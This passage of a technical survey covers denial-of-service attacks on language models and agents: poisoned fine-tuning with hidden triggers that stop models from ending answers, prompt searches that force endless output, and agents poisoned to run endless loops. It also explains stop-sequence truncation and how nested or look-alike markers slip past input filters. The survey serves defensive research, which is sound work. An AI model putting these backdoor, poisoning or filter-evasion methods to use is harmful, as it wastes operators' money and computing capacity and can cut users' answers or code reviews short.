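The researchers note that a stricter output cap would have helped. With a cap of B tokens and a constant h, the average length is (1 − (1 − h)ᴮ) / h. For h = 1/6,019, this gives:

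| Output cap | Average length under attack | Compared with 128 tokens | Answers that reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,019 | 47 times | |
| 4,096 | 2,971 | 23 times | 51% |
| 1,000 | 921 | 7 times | 85% |
| 256 | 251 | 2 times | 96% |

The real answers varied less in length than they would if h were constant. None had more than 7,382 tokens, so at least 58% must have been longer than 4,096 tokens.

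A cap on output length limits the cost of an attack but doesn't recover the part of the answer that the model never reached. In an agent, that part may include the next tool call. Agents also need high caps for legitimate work, such as writing a long program file, and a higher cap lets an attack generate more output.

Geiping and colleagues used the same search method to do the opposite. They found texts of only 16 tokens that made LLaMA-2 write the end token immediately, whatever instruction came before. One of these texts contained no letters. The researchers suggest that such a text could interrupt an agent's work, and in theory could let an outsider shut down an agent that its operators no longer control.

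### Poisoned fine-tuning

An attacker can also change the model itself. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first tried plain requests, asking seven models to repeat a word, count or write a long article, with target lengths of up to 16,000. The models refused or stopped early, and their answers averaged less than 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that a model's longest answers are about as long as the longest ones in its fine-tuning data. If so, anyone who can add longer answers to that data can raise the limit.

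In one test, GPT-4o was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on nine normal examples and one in which the answer repeated a word for 16,384 tokens, the most the model could write. This cost less than a dollar. Afterwards, GPT-4o filled all 16,384 tokens whenever someone asked it to repeat something, compared with an average of 489 after fine-tuning on normal examples only. Its answers to other questions kept their usual length and quality.

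Someone who publishes a model controls the whole training process and can add a hidden trigger. Gao and colleagues put a short phrase into 1% of the training questions and deleted the end token from the matching answers. This had little effect on most of the models. With the trigger, LLaMA-2-7B wrote 134.6 tokens on average, compared with 135.3 without poisoning. Of the four models tested, only Mistral-7B reacted strongly, with 2,843 tokens. Deleting the token probably does little because the other 99% of the examples still teach the model to stop.

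The attack became much stronger when the poisoned answers also followed a pattern that could go on forever, such as counting. The averages then ranged from about 3,000 to 9,600 tokens. The strongest version changed the quantity that training minimises:

loss = usual loss + λ × average of log h(t) over the answer

The extra term applies only to the poisoned examples and falls as the end token becomes less likely. Because the term uses a logarithm, it has no lower limit, and halving h reduces the loss by the same amount however small h already is. With this term, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B reached the cap of 16,384 tokens every time on one set of questions, and the other two models averaged 13,658 and 15,566. Without the trigger, all four models behaved almost normally, so a buyer's tests would probably miss the problem.

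Gao and colleagues also poisoned models that work as agents:

| Agent | What the trigger makes it do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | Writes a program with an endless loop | 100% |
| Operates a computer | Runs a command that waits almost 28 hours | 90% and 100% |
| Shops online | Keeps trying to buy a product with a broken purchase button | 97.2% and 100% |

The two figures are for a smaller and a larger model. In these attacks, the model produces its end token and finishes its message normally, but then the tool hangs or the agent repeats the same step. A time limit on tools and a maximum number of steps would help, but an output cap would not.

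### Do the older attacks work on newer models?

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) uses three open reasoning models to compare the method of Geiping and colleagues with Engorgio, which lowers the end token's score directly, and a new attack introduced in the paper. The table shows the average number of tokens for school maths problems.

| Model | No attack | Geiping and colleagues | Engorgio | Chatter Attack |
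|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 424 | 1,159 | 569 | 13,346 |
| QwQ-32B | 991 | 829 | 1,450 | 3,298 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 364 | 850 | 1,980 |

The older methods had much less effect than in 2024, and one made QwQ-32B's answers shorter. Miao and colleagues had little reason to tune rival methods well, so the gap may be somewhat too large. Their explanation is still plausible. A model that samples its tokens writes something different each time, and an input tuned to produce one long sequence stops working once the model departs from that sequence.

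Miao and colleagues' attack fixes only the first few words of the answer, a short phrase that suggests doubt, and tries to keep the model's attention on that phrase. The model then goes on questioning its reasoning. They also prove a lower limit on the answer's average length. If the model starts with the phrase with probability q, and the end token's probability never exceeds p afterwards, the average length is at least q/(2p). This holds as long as p isn't below roughly 1 divided by the cap on answer length. For example, if q is 80% and p is 0.1%, the average is at least 400 tokens. The proof assumes that the attack keeps p low, which only the experiments can test.

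Attackers can also use images or speech to delay the end of an agent's answer. According to *BenchOverflow* (2026), altered images have delayed the end token, making answers about eight times as long. Another image attack adds up to 19 times as many tokens, but users don't see them, so the answer looks normal. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) applies the same idea to speech models by adding calculated noise to a recording, which requires the model's weights.

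### Attacks through the API alone

An attacker targeting a commercial model can only send prompts and see how long the answers are. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this situation in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*. They trained a small network to write a prefix of up to 64 tokens, rewarding it mainly for the length of the answers the prefix caused.

They report an over-generation factor, which is the answer's length divided by the model's context window, and a stall rate, which is the share of answers that reach the length cap without an end token. The cap was usually four times the context window. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 runs.

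| Model | Factor without attack | Factor with attack | Stall rate without attack | Stall rate with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Phi-3 results fit a constant h well. A stall rate of 46% at 16,384 tokens corresponds to an h of about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, 82% of answers should pass 4,096 tokens and 68% should pass 8,192. The measured shares were 79% and 64%. Under attack, Phi-3's chance of ending its answer therefore seems to depend very little on what it has already written.

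LLaMA-2-7B and Pythia are base models, not trained to hold a conversation, so they are bad at stopping even without an attack. Even a prefix of random tokens raised LLaMA-2-7B's average output from 1,477 to 3,708 tokens. The chat model in the last row never stalled.

Manu and colleagues also tried a simpler search for prompts of three to seven English words. On Phi-3, these prompts had a factor of 1.39 on their own but only 0.74 after an ordinary instruction. An agent's prompt contains far more text than one instruction, which would probably weaken the attack further. They tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and context windows under 32,000 tokens, so their results are weak evidence about the models behind today's agents.

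Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, attacked larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the full DeepSeek-R1. Their program represents a 20-token prompt as a short list of numbers and adjusts them after each answer to make the next answer longer. It converts the numbers into text using an open model's vocabulary, so it needs only the provider's answers.

The attack reached the test's limit of 4,096 output tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two other models after a search that used only 10,000 tokens. The search cost about 10 cents for Gemini and 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1. It needed up to 100,000 tokens for the other four models.

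These low token counts are less impressive than they look, because a search limited to 10,000 tokens can generate only two answers of 4,096 tokens and so has hardly any time to improve its prompts. Reasoning models also often write that much without an attack. QwQ-32B, for example, averaged 3,956 tokens on one set of ordinary maths questions in tests by Miao and colleagues, so an answer that reaches 4,096 tokens may well have been about to end.

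The prompts also transferred poorly to other models. Prompts made for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers led other Llama models to generate fewer than 800 tokens. They worked better on models trained on the same answers, which suggests that the weakness comes from the fine-tuning data rather than the model's design.

### Do other users have to wait?

Li and colleagues tried to overload only their own server, not commercial services. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four older consumer graphics cards, and they sent it ten attack prompts per minute. After about 80 prompts, it ran out of memory and many requests failed. Capping answers at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the server slowed down even with a cap of 256.

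But ten 256-token answers per minute come to only 43 tokens per second. A server that can't sustain this would also struggle with a few ordinary users, so the result depends heavily on the weak hardware and software.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, got a very different result with vLLM. When 50 to 75% of requests were attacks that caused endless answers, other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token. vLLM rebuilds its batch at every step, so short requests can join and leave while a long answer occupies one place in the batch.

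This protection fails when memory runs out. The server stores data for every token of every unfinished answer, and new requests have to wait once the memory is full. Wang and colleagues designed an attack to fill it, which made the wait for the first token at least 75 times as long as normal. Full memory is probably also why Miao and colleagues found waits two to three times as long on their own vLLM server, even though only 10% of the requests were attacks.

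When an agent reads a poisoned web page, the main victim is therefore its owner, who waits and pays for the tokens. Other users suffer if many agents read such pages at the same time or the server has little memory to spare.

Providers can reduce the harm to other users by processing long answers in turns. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that pauses each answer after a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, and sends it to the back of the queue. The scheduler kept a larger server running throughout an attack by one user, but it slowed down legitimate long answers.

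### Can software detect that a model is stuck?

Endless output also occurs without an attacker. In early 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in the forum thread *Agent Gets Stuck on "Thinking"* that its agent had repeated what looks like the name of a start token in its reasoning until the request timed out. Another user wrote that each failed attempt cost about $5. Cursor's staff called it a known bug and later said it should be resolved, but they didn't explain the cause, and nobody in the thread suggested an attack.

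A provider could stop such answers early by looking for repeated text, but simple filters miss many loops. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tested a filter that looks for token sequences occurring more than five times. The filter caught 68% of looping answers when it checked sequences of three tokens, but only 36% when it checked sequences of seven. In the ThinkTrap experiments, a similar filter only delayed the server's collapse, because the answers repeated ideas in different words.

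In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the activity of the model's neurons to detect loops. They recorded which neurons were active at each token and compared the patterns. In normal answers, a token shared about 85% of its pattern with the most similar other token in the answer, while in loops this overlap rose above 95%. After the first 400 tokens, a small classifier uses this similarity to decide whether to stop the answer.

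Across six open models, the classifier was right in 95.24% of cases. It takes 0.36 milliseconds, while GPT-4o needs roughly 14 to 25 milliseconds to write a token, so it adds little delay. But it found only half of the loops on LLaMA-2-13B, and it wrongly stopped 2.59% of normal answers. At that rate, a task with 100 answers long enough to be checked has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, so the agent's harness would have to retry a stopped answer instead of abandoning the task.

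The classifier also needs access to the model's internal values, which providers have but developers who use a commercial API don't. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) suggests that providers could act even earlier, since the internal values of reasoning models showed signs of a coming loop about 1,500 tokens before the text began to repeat.

A provider that suspects a loop can make the model more likely to end its answer, instead of cutting the answer off. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that does this by raising the end token's score, which the attacker lowers. Adding 5 to the score multiplies the odds of ending by about 148. For Phi-3 under attack, h would rise from 1 in 21,000 to about 1 in 140. The same change would also cut normal answers short. If the chance of ending in mid-sentence is normally 1 in 100,000 per token, it would rise to about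 1 in 670, and a 1,000-token answer would end too early 77% of the time. The provider can therefore raise the score only when it has good evidence of a loop.

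## What happens when a stop sequence turns up in ordinary text?

If a developer chooses a stop sequence that is common in ordinary writing, an answer can break off mid-sentence even though the model and the server are working as designed.

### How the server finds a match

The source code of vLLM shows the procedure, which runs whenever the model produces new tokens:

1. The server turns the new tokens into text and adds it to the answer so far.
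2. It searches the new text for each stop sequence, going back far enough to catch one that began in earlier tokens.
3. If it finds one, it ends the answer just before the match. (An option keeps the stop sequence in the answer.)

When an application displays the answer as the model writes it, the server mustn't send part of a stop sequence before checking whether the rest follows. vLLM always holds back one character fewer than the length of the longest stop sequence. The matcher in docs.rs' *llm_tokenizer/stop.rs* holds text back only when it could be the start of a match. If the stop sequence is "Hello world", this matcher holds back "Hello" until the next token shows whether "world" follows.

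Both programs search only the model's output, so a stop sequence takes effect only if the model writes it. This often happens when the model quotes, summarises or edits a text that contains the sequence. The search also finds a stop sequence inside a longer string, so a stop sequence of three hash marks matches the first three in a row of four.

### Three hash marks

In Markdown, a notation for formatting text, three hash marks at the start of a line make a heading. Developers also use them to separate the parts of a prompt, and set them as a stop sequence so that the model doesn't write the next part itself. The first version of Vicuna, from March 2023, used them as its separator. Two weeks later FastChat, the project behind Vicuna, switched to the end token, which made it easier to tell when to stop.

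tianpan.co's *The Stop-Sequence Footgun* describes how the two uses collide. A customer pastes a problem report into a support chatbot, with three hash marks before the heading "Steps I tried". The model starts to answer, reaches its own first heading, and the API returns two sentences and nothing more. The support team then files the complaint as a decline in the model's quality. The post gives no data, so this is an illustration and not a documented incident, but the mechanism follows directly from how matching works.

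The model may have copied the customer's heading, or it may have written a new one because Markdown in the prompt makes Markdown in the answer more likely. The second case is harder to foresee because the new heading doesn't appear in the input. An agent that writes reports or README files will produce headings regardless of what it reads.

It may be hard to tell from the logs that a stop sequence cut an answer short. OpenAI's API gives the same finish reason as it does for a complete answer, and software between the server and the developer can discard more specific information. In *How to get the stop_reason in `llm.invoke`?*, septemberlemon reports a case where vLLM's response included the string that had matched, a line break, but LangChain passed on only the ordinary finish reason.

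### Stop sequences that spoiled benchmark scores

The best measurements of this fault come from benchmarks, where researchers know the right answers and can see what a bad stop sequence costs.

DROP is a reading test in which many answers are numbers. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the evaluation software used a full stop as the stop sequence, so a model trying to answer 12.25 was cut off at 12. None of the five models examined closely got a decimal answer right. In about 10% of cases, the right answer was a decimal and the model's output matched it up to the decimal point. Hugging Face removed DROP from its leaderboard. The colon caused similar trouble on a school maths benchmark. *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* includes a correct solution that broke off after "divide by 3:", just before the calculation.

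Hugging Face thought a line break would be a better stop sequence for DROP. RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark with 30,000 questions, uses one. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. Qwen3.6, a newer kind of model, writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning contains a line break, so the server stopped the model before it reached the answer. It scored 0.0% with the stop sequence and 85.9% after the researchers removed it.

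They also raised the output cap and stripped out the reasoning before scoring. Neither change could have helped on its own, because there was no answer to score. The other nine models didn't have this problem, so a stop sequence that works in tests on one model can break an application when the developer switches to another.

A stop sequence may cause the same failure when it appears in a model's hidden reasoning, where the developer can't see it. In *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*, a user asked several OpenAI reasoning models to repeat "Testing!", with the exclamation mark as the stop sequence. o1 and o3-mini correctly returned "Testing", but o1-mini returned a server error. o1-mini answered normally when the stop sequence was a rare string. The user concluded that o1-mini had written an exclamation mark while reasoning and that the server had stopped it there. This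 explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of requests, and nobody from OpenAI confirmed it in the thread.

### The risk over a whole task

An agent calls its model many times, so even rare collisions add up. If each call has a probability p of a collision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one truncated answer in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 2% and 20 calls, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The table gives other combinations. The middle row uses tianpan.co's example of a stop sequence that appears in one in 300 user messages, with every appearance counted as a collision. All three rates are hypothetical.

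| Chance of a collision per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.7% | 6.5% | 28.4% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 86.7% |

Real collisions probably cluster, because the calls in a task tend to deal with the same documents. Suppose that one task in ten involves a Markdown file, and that 20% of the calls in those tasks collide. The average over all calls is still 2%, but only about 10% of 20-call tasks have any truncated answers, and those tasks average about four each. The formula therefore overstates how many tasks are affected and understates the number of truncated answers in each affected task. It doesn't apply when an attacker plants the string in a document that the agent is sure to quote.

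The harm a truncation does depends on where it falls. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scientific requests, recorded how 1,602 runs ended. Of the 1,354 that ended cleanly, 47.4% succeeded by a majority of their assessments. None of the other 248 did. Most of those 248 had filled the context window, so they are only indirect evidence about stop sequences, but they suggest that a run which breaks off at the end is usually worthless. If a stop sequence instead cuts the model off mid-task, the model may see its unfinished text in the next prompt and carry on.

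### Why early agents stopped at "Observation:"

Before model providers offered a separate format for tool calls, agents requested tools in plain text. In a method called ReAct, the model is prompted to write a thought, the name of a tool and the tool's input, each after a fixed label. The tool's result goes after the next label, "Observation:".

After writing the tool's input, the model tends to write "Observation:" and an invented result. A weather agent, for example, could make up a temperature. Developers therefore made "Observation:" a stop sequence. The server halts the model at that point, and the harness runs the tool and adds the real result. LangChain's *create_react_agent* still sets this stop sequence by default.

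Suppose such an agent reads a laboratory report that has "Observation:" at the start of several lines. If the user asks for a summary and the model keeps the report's layout, the answer ends at the first of those lines. If the model writes the word during a thought, the output stops there and contains neither a tool request nor a final answer. The worst case is probably a request to save the text to a file. The tool's input also stops at "Observation:", where every tool request normally ends, so the harness may save an incomplete file without reporting an error.

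A separate finish reason for stop sequences, like Anthropic's, wouldn't reveal the error, because every successful tool call in this design also ends with a match. According to Supermodel Tools' *_stop()*, some older LangChain agents reduce the risk by starting the stop sequence with a line break. The word then no longer stops generation when it appears mid-sentence, but it still does when it appears as a heading.

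### How far have structured tool calls replaced this?

Newer APIs return tool calls in a separate field of the response. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a field that holds the tool's name and its arguments in JSON. The word "Observation:" inside an argument is then ordinary text, unless the developer has set it as a stop sequence.

LangChain has moved its ReAct function to a package called "classic". The documentation describes the function as older and not well suited to production, and recommends a newer one. LangChain 0.3 had a similar warning. However, a program that still uses the old function gets the stop sequence unless its developer turns it off.

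Not every current framework uses JSON by default. The default agent in Hugging Face's smolagents library writes tool calls as Python code, though the library also offers an agent that writes them in JSON. Developers may also be using a stop sequence without knowing it. In *Error: custom stop words are not implemented for completions*, a user of the agent framework CrewAI got an error for stop words they hadn't asked for, and suspected that CrewAI adds one by itself.

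OpenAI has removed stop sequences from many of its newer products. Its documentation lists them as unsupported on o3 and o4-mini, and users report the same for GPT-5.4. Its Responses API, which it recommends for new projects, rejects the `stop` parameter as unknown, as a user found in *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?*. If an agent uses that API, ordinary text can't trigger a stop sequence on OpenAI's servers, although the agent's harness may still search the finished text for markers. Anthropic still supports stop sequences, and its documentation shows them with Claude Opus 5.5.

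These documents show what frameworks recommend, but not how many agents in use still rely on the old format. The problem is most likely in agents that companies built in 2023 and never rewrote, which current documentation is least likely to cover.

### A code editor and a shell tool

Structured tool calls don't help when other parts of the harness use their own markers. In Markdown, three backticks open and close a code block. According to Thought Eddies' *Cursor Triple Backticks Stop Sequence*, the code editor Cursor also used them as a stop sequence. The blogger, who writes posts in Markdown, often asked Cursor to revise a whole file, but the revision would end at the first code block.

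Cursor probably had the model put its revised text inside a code block, so that the closing backticks marked the end. This works for a program, which rarely contains triple backticks, but not for an article about programming. The author worked around this by telling the model to write three carets instead and changing them back by hand. The report is undated, and Cursor may have fixed the problem since.

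A similar fault in gptme, an open-source agent that runs commands on the user's computer, occurred in command output rather than model output. To detect when a command has finished, gptme's shell tool prints an end marker after it and reads the output line by line until the marker appears. Bob (2026) reports in *The Silent Data Loss Bug in Agent Shell Tooling* that when the output didn't end with a line break, the marker landed on the same line as the last piece of output. The tool then discarded the whole line, so a command that printed only "yes" came back empty.

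The command still reported success, so nothing indicated to the agent that text was missing. If it was reading a one-line settings file with no final line break, it would treat the file as empty and might use default settings. The bug went unnoticed for months. One of the project's tests covered this situation, but its check was too loose to detect the missing text.

The fix, published in March 2026, takes 11 lines and keeps whatever comes before the marker. But in the code Bob shows, the tool still treats any line containing the marker as the end of the output. Bob's post quotes such a line, so an agent that prints a saved copy of the post could still lose the rest of the text.

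### Accidents and attacks

None of these cases involved an attacker, and there doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which someone planted a stop sequence to cut an agent's answer short. The closest demonstrated attack muted Bing Chat by planting an instruction that got the model to write an end token.

An attack with a stop sequence would have one advantage over muting: the text can look innocent. There is no reason for a filter to block a Markdown heading or the word "Observation:". The attacker could also influence where the answer breaks off. If an agent quotes each part of a program as it reviews it, a comment containing the stop sequence just above a malicious function might end the review before it reaches that function. The user would then receive a favourable review that covers only the code before the comment.

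The attacker would have to guess the stop sequence, which is easy if the developer chose a common one. The site tianpan.co recommends generating a random string for each request, so that nobody can guess it and ordinary text won't contain it by chance. But the prompt must contain the string for the model to write it, so an attacker could still plant text telling the model to repeat it.

A researcher could run a controlled test with little effort by giving an agent three versions of the same documents, one with the stop sequence, one with a similar string that isn't a stop sequence, and one with neither, and counting how many answers break off in each. The similar string is needed because unusual formatting may shorten answers by itself. To estimate the risk for real agents, the researcher would also have to vary the task, since a model that edits a document will copy far more of it than one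 that answers a question about it.

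## Does cleaning the input work?

The obvious defence against a control string is sanitisation, which means making the string harmless before the model or the server reads it. This works well against special tokens if the software catches every one, but many current tokenisers make that difficult. It helps much less with failures involving stop sequences, safeguards or endless answers, because those don't need a special token in the input.

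### Four ways to treat a marker

Suppose an agent reads a file that contains [END], a marker its model uses to close a message. The software can reject the file, delete the marker, escape it (rewrite it so that it no longer matches), or leave it unchanged and encode its characters as ordinary text.

| Method | What it stops | What it breaks | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Every marker on the filter's list | The task, unless the harness can go on without the text | The whole text |
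| Delete | Every marker on the list, if the filter repeats | Programs and documents that need the marker | The marker, usually without notice |
| Escape | Every marker on the list, until other software reverses the change | Exact copying | Nothing, if the harness can reverse the change |
| Encode as ordinary text | The reserved number | Nothing in the text | Nothing |

Rejecting, deleting and escaping all depend on a list of markers. Each model family has its own markers, so a developer who switches models may need a new list. Encoding needs no list if the tokeniser treats all untrusted text as ordinary text, but only whoever runs the tokeniser can set this up. A developer who uses a commercial API has to rely on the provider or edit the text.

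tiktoken rejects by default, but it can also encode. According to the source code of MaxText, a library for training language models, passing an empty list of forbidden tokens makes tiktoken treat their spellings as natural text.

### Why one deletion pass is not enough

Suppose a filter deletes [END] from the text [E[END]ND]. Once the marker in the middle is gone, the text on either side joins to form another [END].

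Web developers have known about this mistake since at least 2006. MITRE's *CWE-182*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a filter that removed "../" to keep visitors out of other folders. When given ".../...//", the filter produced "../".

A fixed number of passes doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can nest the marker more deeply. Getting through each extra pass takes five more characters, so 55 characters are enough to get [END] through ten passes. The filter has to repeat until it finds nothing to delete. *StruQ* (2024), a defence that separates a prompt's instructions from its data, repeats its filter this way. With several markers, the filter must also go back to the start of its list after each deletion, since removing [USER] from [E[USER]ND] leaves [END].

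Running a filter repeatedly can itself create a weakness. If a text consists of n nested copies of [END], a simple filter that removes one copy per pass reads about 2.5 × n² characters in total, or roughly a billion for a tool result of 100,000 characters. A better filter needs only one pass. It builds the cleaned text one character at a time and removes a marker as soon as the text ends in one.

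Deletion can also remove harmless text. *StruQ* deletes `##` because an attacker could use it to fake a delimiter. A minor Markdown heading that starts with `###` then starts with `#`, which makes it the document's title.

### Characters that look alike

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows several ways to write the same text. For example, é can be a single character or an e followed by an accent. Normalisation converts such variants to one form. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* describes four of these forms. Two of them, the compatibility forms, also merge characters that differ only in style. They turn full-width letters, which are common in East Asian text, into ordinary ones, as paultendo shows in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

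A filter that searches for [END] won't find ［ＥＮＤ］, which is written in full-width characters. If another program applies Unicode compatibility normalization after the check, the harmless text turns into the marker. MITRE therefore advises developers to convert input to its final form before they check it. Full-width brackets are also an unreliable way to escape a marker, because the same normalization turns them back into ordinary brackets.

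The tokeniser itself can make this change. According to Hugging Face's *Components*, a tokeniser may include a normaliser that rewrites the text before splitting it. Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* explains that each token added to a vocabulary has a setting for whether the tokeniser looks for it in the normalised text. The setting is off by default for special tokens but on for other added tokens.

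Yang and colleagues tested 16,415 altered versions of special-token markers, using changes such as different capitals, invisible characters and full-width letters. Without a defence, 27.3% still produced a reserved token ID. Filters that matched only the exact markers stopped all of these, so the successful variants probably still contained the original spelling. The risk of Unicode changes getting a marker past a filter therefore seems small for the models tested, though it could be larger for a tokeniser whose normaliser changes more of the text.

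Normalising every document would be a bad solution because the compatibility forms lose information. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) includes superscripts among its examples, so 2⁹ would become 29. A filter can instead normalise a copy, search it, and pass on the original if the copy is clean. The filter must also normalise its list of markers. DeepSeek's markers contain full-width bars, so a filter that converts these to ordinary bars in the text but not in its list would miss the markers.

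### Files that need their markers

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake in a file that contains a chat template, and the harness deletes the template's markers before the model reads the file. The agent corrects the mistake, saves the whole file without the markers, and reports that it has finished the job. Every program that uses the template then starts to build broken prompts.

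Yang and colleagues measured this kind of damage with 200 short tasks. Each task gave the model a block of text containing the model's own markers and asked it to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers or replace them. The table compares the results with the success of three attacks that forge parts of a conversation. All figures are averages over the models tested. The defence called nameless tokenization carefully encodes markers as ordinary text.

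| Treatment of markers | Forged change of speaker succeeds | Forged system message succeeds | Forged tool result succeeds | Exact copies | All four marker tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| Delete | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Replace with a placeholder | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Escape with full-width characters | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 24.1% |
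| Nameless tokenization | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% | 74.0% | 59.9% |

Even without a defence, models rarely copied the block correctly. The researchers explain that a model trying to reproduce one of its own markers outputs the reserved token, which ends its answer. When the markers were encoded as ordinary text, the models copied the block exactly about three times out of four. The escaped version scored zero on copying because the full-width characters were never converted back, so a harness that converted them would probably do better.

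Deletion was more effective than encoding against a forged change of speaker, probably because it also removes the text that looks like a marker. But some of the treatments made other attacks more successful. Ministral-3-8B, a small open model from Mistral, never obeyed a forged tool result when its real markers were left in place, but it obeyed 76.7% of the time when the researchers replaced them with a placeholder. Without the markers, the planted instruction is no longer in a separate tool message, and the model may read it as part of the user's message.

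Cleaning markers from the input doesn't stop an attack that doesn't use them. In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, Willison (2023) got past a prompt's delimiters with text that made the requested summary look complete and then gave a new task.

The marker tasks are artificial, so they don't show how often real documents contain markers. Zhan and colleagues found no markers in 562 harmless tool results from two agent benchmarks, most of them about banking, travel and workplace chat. A coding agent that works on software for language models would encounter markers far more often.

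### The Hugging Face option

Since August 2023, Hugging Face's tokenisers have had an option to encode special tokens as ordinary text, according to Willison. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* lists the option, `split_special_tokens`, as off by default.

If it is turned on for a whole prompt, the tokeniser also encodes the markers that the template adds around the stranger's text as ordinary text, so the model would get a conversation without any real message boundaries. The software therefore has to encode the template and the untrusted text separately, as Karpathy advised, and then join the results.

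This is probably why almost no open model uses the option, by Ding and Xu's estimate. On one slide of their Black Hat Europe talk, they note that inference servers won't start with it on. The slides don't explain how they made the estimate or why the servers fail. A server may fail because it tests the model with a sample prompt at startup and no longer finds the special tokens it expects.

llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, takes a different approach. Its template engine can label every piece of text that came from outside and keep the label while it builds the prompt. Instead of one long string, the engine returns a list of pieces, and the server can then look for special tokens only in the pieces without a label. A developer has to activate this feature, and the documentation for llama.cpp lists some side effects. For instance, some templates put a space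 before a message so that the tokeniser can combine it with the first word. When the space and the message are separate pieces, it becomes a token of its own.

The engine's rule for joined text also looks risky. When a template combines texts with a join function, the engine labels the result as outside text only if every part had that label. A template that joins outside text with its own could therefore produce an unlabelled piece, which the server would search for special tokens. Simple concatenation, which is more common in templates, keeps the pieces and their labels separate.

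### Why the option misses many tool markers

Two surveys from September 2026 examined what `split_special_tokens` covers. Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public model hub. They excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokeniser wouldn't load without running the publisher's code, which left 256. They ran sample conversations through each template and recorded the special tokens in the result to find out which markers it uses. They then placed the spelling of each marker in a user's message, by itself, in a sentence and in several altered forms.

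With the option on, 56.6% of the tokenisers still turned at least one typed marker into its reserved number, compared with all of them by default. The results differ greatly between model families:

| Family | Models | Vulnerable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| NVIDIA | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
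| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 50.8% |

Zhan and colleagues went down a similar list of downloads until they had 400 models with a chat template and a tokeniser that loaded normally. Many of these models share a tokeniser, so they grouped those that behaved identically and got 67 distinct configurations. They encoded each added token with and without the option and noted which stayed whole. They counted only tokens that someone could insert by typing their spelling in a message.

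In 33 of the 67 configurations, the option left tool-protocol tokens intact. These tokens mark where a tool call or result begins and ends, and the researchers also counted the delimiters around a model's reasoning. The affected configurations had between 1 and 19 such tokens, with a median of 4, and covered 255 of the 400 models (64%).

The two surveys report different figures but are consistent. The affected half of the configurations accounts for almost two thirds of the models because it includes popular ones, such as Qwen's. Both surveys found no gap in the Llama and gpt-oss models they checked. Neither shows how much each model is used, since a download count is a poor measure of how many agents run on a model.

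The cause is a setting in the tokeniser's configuration. Developers can register a token they add to the vocabulary as special or as an ordinary added token. The tokeniser replaces both kinds in the text with their reserved numbers, but the option only affects tokens registered as special. It leaves the others whole without raising an error. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, 144 models (56.2%) had at least one marker that wasn't registered as special, one fewer than the 145 that remained vulnerable.

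Developers probably have a practical reason for registering tool markers this way. Software often removes special tokens when it turns a model's output back into text, as Hugging Face explains. A harness that finds tool calls by searching for their markers would then miss the calls. Registering all tool markers as special would close the gap in the option, but it could stop the agent's tools from working.

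### How nameless tokenization works

Yang and colleagues propose to remove the spellings of markers from the tokeniser altogether. The markers keep their reserved numbers, but no text can produce them. The researchers call this nameless tokenization, and it works as follows:

1. The software copies the tokeniser and empties the table that links the spellings of added tokens to their numbers. It also removes the step that adds markers at the start or end of a text. The copy can still encode any text, but only as ordinary tokens.
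2. The software runs the chat template with a placeholder in place of each message, so the result contains only markers that the template wrote.
3. It cuts this result at the markers and inserts their reserved numbers directly.
4. It puts the real messages back where the placeholders were and encodes everything between the markers with the copied tokeniser.

In step 4, the software encodes as one piece all the text between two markers, including any template text around the message. This avoids llama.cpp's problem with the extra space.

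Let C be the set of reserved numbers that the template uses, and let E(t) be the set of numbers that the copied tokeniser produces for a text t. The method guarantees that E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t. A list of forbidden strings can't guarantee this because it may be missing a marker.

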